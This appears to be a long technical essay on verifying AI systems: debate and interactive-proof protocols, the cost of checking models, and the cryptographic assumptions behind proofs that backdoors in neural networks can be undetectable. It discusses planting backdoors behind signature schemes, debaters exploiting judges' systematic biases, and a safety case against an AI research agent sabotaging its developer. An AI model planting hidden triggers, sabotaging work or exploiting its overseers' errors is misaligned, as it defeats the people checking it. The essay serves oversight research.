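The claim that a model has no backdoor is harder to check. A prover could divide the possible prompts into ranges and claim that none contains a trigger, but the conclusion holds only if every subclaim is true. This argument's ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, so debate would do no better than searching for a trigger at random. Someone would have to find a different argument, perhaps based on the weights or the training process, that might be stable.

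The guarantee also holds on average over questions, not for each one. If the prover can answer every subclaim it raises and training reaches a suitable equilibrium, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, but nothing identifies the ones it gets wrong.

### Returning to a single helper

Debate assumes that the two systems have equal abilities and that one has a reason to be truthful. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change.

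Suppose a conclusion rests on 100,000 human judgements, and changing up to 1% of them would not affect it. The prover predicts all the judgements and commits to the list. The verifier then asks people about 300 randomly chosen items. If the prover got more than 1% of the list wrong, the chance that all 300 predictions are correct is below 5%. Otherwise, the conclusion stands. Ordinary interactive proofs can check the rest of the computation. The full protocols are more complicated because later questions may depend on earlier answers.

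| Method | What the honest helper must do | Human judgements | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Possibly exponential work | One verdict per debate | Both sides play as well as possible |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Write out the whole argument | A number proportional to K² | People could check every step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Answer every subclaim it raises | One per debate | The argument is stable |
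| Single prover, robust result | Carry out the computation | About 1/ε | Changing a fraction ε of the judgements leaves the result unchanged |

The most efficient version of the single-prover method protects only against provers with limited computing power. It uses cryptography to stop the prover from changing its list later, so here a hardness assumption helps the verifier.

### Is the model as good as the seller says?

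A helper can also reduce how much data a verifier needs. The lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80% with a modest number of tests, but finding out whether another model of the same type would have reached 95% is much harder.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) shows how a seller can prove that no other model is much better than the one being sold. Suppose a bank buys a rule that grants loans to everyone above a certain income, and the rule is wrong about 12% of applicants. The seller points out that 10% of applicants earn under £20,000 and would repay, while another 10% earn over £30,000 and would default. A cut-off below £20,000 accepts all of these defaulters, and a higher one rejects all of these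 good borrowers. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about at least 10% of applicants, so the seller's rule is within two percentage points of the best. To verify this, the bank only has to check the two percentages.

If each of d professions has its own cut-off, the seller supplies d such pairs of groups. The bank can check them all together by testing whether a random sample of applicants matches the claimed proportions. This takes about √d examples, while learning the cut-offs takes about d. For 10,000 professions and a fixed accuracy, checking takes 100 examples and learning takes 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The original guarantee allows an error rate of up to twice the best possible, plus ε, but Shafer describes a later result that does not need the factor of two.

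Saachi Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that this saving has a limit. For every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, whatever the prover does. Learning takes about d/ε² examples, so for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, a prover can reduce the number needed from about a million to about 10,000 at best.

For some classes of classifiers, checking takes almost as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class with about d² possible inputs. The correct label for every input is "yes", but each classifier answers "no" on half of them, so the best classifier is the one whose "no" half comes up least often. To check a claim about which classifier is best, the verifier has to learn how common the inputs are. Until some input appears twice in the sample, however, the verifier can hardly tell whether all the inputs are equally common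 or only half of them ever occur. Repeats become likely only after about d examples, which is nearly as many as learning takes. This barrier is statistical, and a more powerful prover would not remove it.

A prover can also supply a better kind of data. Researchers believe that "Fourier-sparse" functions, which are weighted sums of a few parities, are computationally hard to learn from random examples alone, but they are easy to learn for someone who can ask for the function's value on any chosen input. The verifier can have the prover ask these questions, and include some whose answers the verifier already knows, to catch a prover that lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends this kind of verification to more classes of functions.

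*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a verifier that uses two competing provers, one of them honest, to choose the better of two models it can only query. If one model is wrong on one input in ten million and the other on two in ten million, ordinary testing needs the correct answers for tens of millions of inputs to tell them apart. With the two provers, the verifier needs the correct answer for only one input.

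The method focuses on inputs where the models disagree. One prover states how many of these there are in total and in each half of the possible inputs. The other prover points to a false count, and they keep halving that part until they reach a single input, much as in the prime-counting debate. The verifier can then draw random inputs from those where the models disagree. The provers supply the correct answers for these, and if the provers disagree, the verifier looks up one answer itself.

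Canetti and colleagues also prove that the provers may need exponential time, assuming that certain standard problems are exponentially hard. If the verifier's only information about the input distribution comes from the samples it draws, it needs at least about 1/η samples to choose a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's. So even with competing provers, a developer who has only random user traffic can't distinguish failure rates of one in a billion with a few thousand tests.

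### Trying it out

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a simple image classifier, the judge, to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits by revealing pixels in turn. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, which made the judge's task easier than in most arguments.

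In later experiments, judges answered questions about long stories they could not read, while debaters could quote from the text. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people. The judges were right 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

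These results are encouraging, but a quotation from a story can usually settle these debates, and few real disputes can be settled so easily. The debaters were also much weaker than current models, so the experiments provide little evidence about systems that understand their judges better than the judges understand the subject.

People also make mistakes, but the theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judges, but debaters could learn to exploit systematic ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this risk by having a language model present the same facts and conclusion in different styles.

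When a program can do the checking, human error matters less. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer together with a proof that a fixed verifier accepts. They trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18 and the proof is the pair of numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The equation implies that any number dividing both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18.

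An accepted proof supports the particular answer a user has received, whereas an accuracy figure describes a model's average performance. The model may still fail to prove some correct answers. A fixed verifier is possible only where somebody can write down what a correct answer is, so *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also trains the verifier. It tests this approach on comparing networks of points and checking computer code. A trained verifier can cover more tasks, but it may have learned to accept wrong answers.

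*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. The agent must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must imply being mostly honest. The agent must also stay honest once deployed, and the setting must tolerate some errors. The theorems on debate mainly concern the link between winning and honesty. The last condition excludes uses in which one false answer could cause a disaster.

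### What a helper cannot supply

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. The same is true of anything that the available data do not reveal, such as what users will ask next year. A helper can find evidence that the verifier would have missed, or suggest an experiment that would produce new evidence. But if the existing evidence fits both answers, a more intelligent helper can only argue more persuasively for one of them.

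A helper also cannot supply the standard of good behaviour. In every version of debate, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the judgements that people would give on the individual steps. If people consistently approve of something harmful, the honest strategy in the game is to predict that approval. Robustness to a small fraction of wrong judgements doesn't help with an error that most people share. A helper could predict every verdict and still not know what the judges want, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to verdicts as it does to other behaviour.

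## How firm the hardness assumptions are

Statistical barriers are theorems about data, but most computational barriers rest on unproved assumptions. In late 2026, AI systems disproved one widely used assumption and found a weakness in part of another. The table lists the assumptions behind the main barriers.

| Barrier | Assumption | Efficient quantum attack known? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying every ReLU network | P differs from NP | No |
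| Learning a robust classifier when the labels depend on a secret key | One-way functions exist | Not on the best candidates |
| Finding a trigger by querying a backdoored model | Secure digital signatures exist | On some schemes in use, but not on all |
| Seeing the tampering in a cosine network's weights | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Not on lattices in general |
| Seeing the tampering in the weights of a network with a zero cut-off | Planted clique conjecture | No |
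| Catching triggers as they arrive | One-way functions and program obfuscation both exist | On the 2021 obfuscator of Jain, Lin and Sahai |
| Filtering prompts with much less computing than the chatbot | Time-lock puzzles exist | On the 1996 design |

If one-way functions exist, then P differs from NP. Every later row of the table implies that one-way functions exist, and John Rompel proved in 1990 that one-way functions are enough to build signatures. A proof that one-way functions do not exist would therefore refute everything in the table except P ≠ NP. A fast algorithm for planted clique would refute only the planted clique conjecture.

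The existence of one-way functions is a safer assumption than the security of any particular cipher, because it is false only if every candidate one-way function can be broken. Leonid Levin described a specific function that is one-way if any function is.

The evidence for these assumptions is mostly failed attacks. Like a series of passed tests, these failures are mainly evidence that the problems are hard for the kind of attacker who has tried, and until recently those attackers were people using human methods.

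### A hypothesis about logical puzzles

The assumption disproved by AI systems concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a set of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each naming at most three variables. Exhaustive search over n variables tries 2^n combinations. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster method, published by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer in 1985, whose running time grows roughly as 1.618^n. For 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about 10^30 to about 10^21, but each extra variable still multiplies the time by about 1.618.

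The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that this growth factor cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. More exactly, for some ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in time 2^(εn). The hypothesis implies that P differs from NP but is much stronger.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Cook quotes the bound from a simplified version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali. For every ε above zero, an algorithm solves puzzles with n variables and m conditions in at most

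C (n + m + 1)^c 2^(εn)

steps, where C and c depend only on ε. With ε = 0.01, each extra variable multiplies the last factor by only about 1.007. But C and c can be enormous, and they may grow without limit as ε shrinks.

OpenAI had its result checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The check is useful only if the formal statement means what people think it means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement and found it correct. The bound in the Lean version is weaker than the one in the paper, but it is still subexponential, which is all a disproof of ETH requires.

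Theorists have used the exponential time hypothesis to prove more precise lower bounds than NP-completeness provides. For example, finding a clique of k vertices among n takes, in the worst case, time n raised to a power proportional to k. In 2022 Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier used the hypothesis to show that known brute-force methods of fitting a one-layer ReLU network to data were essentially the best possible. A stronger version, SETH, makes a similar claim about puzzles whose conditions contain more variables. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song used SETH to argue that the attention step in a transformer must, in some cases, take time close to the square of the text's length.

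OpenAI's algorithm handles conditions of any fixed length, so Szeider concludes that no lower bound can rely on ETH or SETH any longer. The bounds may still be true, and someone may yet prove them from a weaker assumption. Canetti and colleagues' lower bound on the work of two competing provers also assumes that certain problems are exponentially hard, so it needs checking against the new algorithm.

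None of this affects NP-completeness results, including the theorem that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A running time such as 2^(n/log n) eventually falls below 2^(εn) for every ε > 0, but it still grows faster than any fixed power of n, and whether P equals NP is still open.

The algorithm also does not solve any puzzle faster in practice. Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the version in the main text simply tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, and that a faster version in an appendix does the same below 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions). The second number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The 1985 method is far better on any puzzle that fits in a computer.

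Ciphers are also safe from the algorithm because turning the search for a key into a 3-SAT puzzle produces many more variables than the key has bits. The puzzle needs a variable for most of the bits that arise during the calculation, as well as for those of the key. Suppose a cipher with a 256-bit key becomes a puzzle with 10,000 variables. A method that takes 2^(εn) steps then beats trying all 2^256 keys only if ε is below about 0.026, even if C is 1.

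The disproof has one consequence for cryptography in the limit of long keys. If a function needs only a number of logic gates proportional to its input length, inverting it cannot take fully exponential time. This does not rule out one-way functions, which only have to resist polynomial-time attacks.

### Lattices with and without structure

The results on lattices came a month later and bear more directly on the theorems about backdoors. Much lattice cryptography relies on a problem called learning with errors. Somebody publishes many weighted sums of a secret list of numbers, each with a small error added. If the secret is 3 and 5 and the weights are 4 and 7, the true sum is 47 and the published one might be 48. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret with school algebra. Nobody has published a fast method that works when there are errors, hundreds of secret numbers, and sums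 that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The weights define a lattice, and recovering the secret amounts to finding the lattice point closest to a given point.

In the unstructured version all the weights are random, so 256 weighted sums of 256 secret numbers need 65,536 weights. The structured version needs only 256, which saves a great deal of storage and time. Each row of weights repeats the previous row shifted by one place, and the number that drops off the end returns at the start with its sign reversed. ML-KEM, the main US standard for key agreement meant to resist quantum computers, uses a small square grid of these 256-by-256 blocks of weights. The degree, n = 256, is the size of a block, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks along each side of the grid, which is 2, 3 or 4.

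On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers that its unreleased Claude models had helped to produce. One gives a quantum algorithm for structured lattices whose running time is quasi-polynomial in the degree. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, gives the time as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

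where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank and a degree of about a million (2^20), n^(log n) is 2^400, while a method that took 2^n steps would need about 2^1,000,000.

These gains appear only at degrees far larger than anyone uses. At a degree of 256, n^(log n) alone would be 2^64, but this simple formula omits very large terms. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, and calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The standards also increase security by raising the rank rather than the degree. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later note by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend on whether anyone can improve how the running time grows with rank.

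Experts have described the result very differently. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written before the papers came out, concludes that these structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) tells users of the standards to do nothing for now, and NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, remains confident in them. The two views are compatible. A bank needs to know how much computation it would take to break a lattice of the size it uses. A hardness assumption in a theorem is a claim about how the required computation grows with size, so Aaronson's standard is the relevant one for proofs about backdoors.

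The attack does not affect the kind of lattice used in the proofs about backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem on cosine networks assumes only that no efficient algorithm solves certain problems on *every* lattice. Structured lattices are a special case, so an algorithm that solves only those does not contradict the assumption. The confusable inputs of Bogdanov and colleagues also seem safe from this attack, since they come from a layer of independent random weights, which has no repeating structure to exploit.

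Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG agrees that some of the findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of these lattices. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured. However, CIRG mentions separate attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. These attacks use OpenAI's disproof of ETH and take slightly less than exponential time.

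CIRG regards Anthropic's failure to find an attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how extensively the models searched for one. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. This would make failed attacks much easier to weigh as evidence.

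### What is public about the December warning

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies issued a joint statement. The agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice to move quickly to the new standards. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected or exactly what the companies had found.

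*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes these undisclosed findings from the published lattice work. In its guidance, the NSA tells organisations to move towards the lattice standards, which supports the distinction.

In the most detailed public analysis, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from that guidance that an ordinary computer can probably attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, far faster than anyone had thought. The guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, and for some related methods, but does not list RSA. Valsorda also argues that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a matching advance in quantum computers, and the agencies mention no such advance.

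The list is weaker evidence than it looks. As Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, the guidance does not describe any listed method as broken, and none was approved for national security systems in the first place. A routine list of unapproved methods might therefore have looked much the same. Valsorda's stronger point is that the NSA now accepts an old curve combined with a new lattice method, contrary to its earlier advice, apparently because organisations can adopt the combination quickly.

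Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a rumour that would fit this reading. The rumour is that a new algorithm can break an N-bit elliptic-curve key in about 2^(N/3) steps, instead of the roughly 2^(N/2) thought necessary. For a 256-bit key, that would cut the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^85, a factor of about seven trillion. Cook estimates that an attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. The rumour includes no new result on RSA. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that other experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

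Even if the rumour is true, it hardly affects the barriers in the table. An attack that takes 2^(N/3) steps is still exponential, so the assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists would still hold. The signature backdoor needs a secure signature scheme, but it doesn't have to be one based on elliptic curves. The obfuscator of Jain, Lin and Sahai has the closest connection to the rumour, because one of its assumptions concerns pairings, which are operations on special elliptic curves. The NSA's list includes cryptography based on pairings. The time-lock puzzles of 1996 use the same kind of large composite number as RSA.

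### The case for planted clique

No comparable result is known against the planted clique conjecture, and Kunisky and Mao's method for smaller cliques does not refute it. The disproof of ETH does not directly affect the conjecture either, because nobody had derived it from ETH.

The sum-of-squares method, a powerful general technique for optimisation problems, is one of the families of algorithm known to fail well below √n. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved this in 2016. Much of the recent evidence comes from low-degree polynomials, which also fail there, and a short calculation shows why.

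Give each pair of people the value +1 if they know each other and −1 if they don't. Without a clique, the total over all pairs averages zero and has a standard deviation of about n/√2. A planted clique of k people adds about k²/2. Measured in standard deviations, the signal is therefore

(k/√n)² / √2.

A degree-three polynomial can use triangles by multiplying the three values within each group of three people and adding up the products. By the same reasoning, the signal is (k/√n)³ / √6. In general, a pattern involving v people gives a signal proportional to (k/√n)^v, so when k is below √n, larger patterns individually give weaker signals.

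| People (n) | Clique (k) | k/√n | Signal from pairs | Signal from triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1 trillion | 63,096 | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

A test can combine many kinds of pattern, and the square of the best combined signal is the sum of the squared signals from each kind. Larger patterns come in more kinds, which is how a clever method can succeed when k is a constant fraction of √n, such as √n/3. But for a clique of size n^0.4, each extra person in a pattern multiplies the squared signal by n^(−0.2). As patterns get larger, the squared signal from each kind shrinks faster than the number of kinds grows, provided that no pattern has more than about log n pairs. The combined signal then tends to zero as n grows, so no polynomial within that limit reliably detects the clique.

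In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed a general rule for symmetrical problems that include some random noise. If polynomials up to a given degree fail on such a problem, every algorithm should need a running time that grows with that degree. If they fail up to a degree somewhat above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm should succeed. Theorists now use this rule to predict where the gap between statistical and computational limits lies in many problems for which they have no reduction from a standard assumption.

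Hopkins's rule has exceptions. In 2020 Justin Holmgren and Alexander Wein used error-correcting codes to build counterexamples to one formal version of it. Lattice methods can find certain hidden directions that low-degree polynomials miss, as long as the data contain almost no noise. In 2025 Rares-Darius Buhai and colleagues constructed a noisy problem on graphs in which polynomials fail up to a degree close to n. Under the rule, solving it should take nearly exponential time, but they solved it in quasi-polynomial time.

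Low-degree evidence therefore rules out one large family of algorithms and is a useful guide to the rest. The known exceptions mostly exploit exact algebraic structure, as Anthropic's attack on lattices did, and nobody has found such structure in a random graph with a planted clique. This is a reason to trust the planted clique conjecture more than many other predictions from the low-degree rule, but the record of failed attacks does not cover AI systems that search for unfamiliar structure.

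Even if the planted clique conjecture is true, it can guarantee only a modest barrier. Exhaustive search finds planted cliques in quasi-polynomial time, so a proof that starts from planted clique cannot show that detecting a backdoor takes longer than that. For large networks, quasi-polynomial time can still be impractically long.

### What happens if an assumption fails

If a reduction turns a backdoor detector into an attack on a hard problem, and that problem proves to be easy, the reduction no longer shows that detection is hard. Inspectors may still be unable to find backdoors, though, because the reduction doesn't turn an attack on the problem into a detector.

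The original proof for the cosine networks, for example, needs a quantum computer to turn a detector into an attack on lattices. If somebody found an efficient quantum algorithm for all lattices, the proof would no longer give any reason to think detection is hard, because it shows only that a detector would lead to such an algorithm. Even then, an inspector with an ordinary computer would have no known way to detect the tampering.

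An attack may also work only in theory, as OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT does. Conversely, an algorithm with no proven guarantee might find backdoors in every network that companies train, even if the assumption remained true for the artificial networks in the theorem.

A dishonest trainer could often respond to a broken assumption by changing the construction, for example by hiding a backdoor behind another signature scheme if elliptic-curve signatures failed. This is why the black-box theorem, which needs only some one-way function to exist, is much firmer than the white-box theorems, which each need one particular problem to be hard.

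### A world without one-way functions

If no one-way functions existed, every function would be easy to invert on typical outputs, which would help inspectors a great deal. Suppose an attacker uses random bits to choose a secret rule and draw some inputs, then labels the inputs by the rule. This procedure is a function from random bits to labelled examples, so a defender could invert it to find random bits that would have produced the examples, and with them a rule that fits. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved that the defender could even choose almost evenly among all the random bits that fit.

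That is enough to learn the rule. Suppose the rule depends on a secret 256-bit key. Before each new input, the defender picks a fitting rule in this way and uses it to predict the label. Whenever the fitting rules disagree substantially, the true label eliminates many of them. By a standard calculation, the expected total number of wrong predictions is at most 128, apart from small errors in the inversion. Over 12,800 examples, that is an expected error rate of at most 1%.

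This would remove the barrier for the pseudorandom tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, and for many hidden conditions that an attacker might install. But the guarantee holds on average over the rules that the attacker's procedure might choose, so it might not cover an unusual rule. The defender also needs informative examples. If a trigger occurs once in 2^256 inputs, every example carries the label "not a trigger", and a defender could almost always be right by predicting that label without learning anything about the trigger. For a signature backdoor, the defender would instead read the public key from the weights and compute the private key from it.

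But the defender would lose much of the security that safe use of AI depends on. Nobody could rely on digital signatures to show that a model's weights came from the claimed developer, or on ordinary encryption to keep thieves from reading them. A trainer could no longer prove cryptographically that it had used the agreed random numbers. In the most efficient single-prover protocol of Chen and colleagues, the prover could change its list of predictions after seeing the questions. One-time pads would still work, but the sender and receiver would first have to share a secret key as long as all their messages combined.

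Proving a property of every ReLU network might still be infeasible in a world without one-way functions, because P could still differ from NP, and hard networks would then exist. Impagliazzo described this possibility in 1995 and named its worst version Pessiland. In Pessiland, even typical instances of some problems are hard, but nobody can create a hard instance together with its solution, so the hardness is useless for cryptography. A developer there could face networks that nobody can verify, and would have no secure digital signatures to protect the networks that had been verified.
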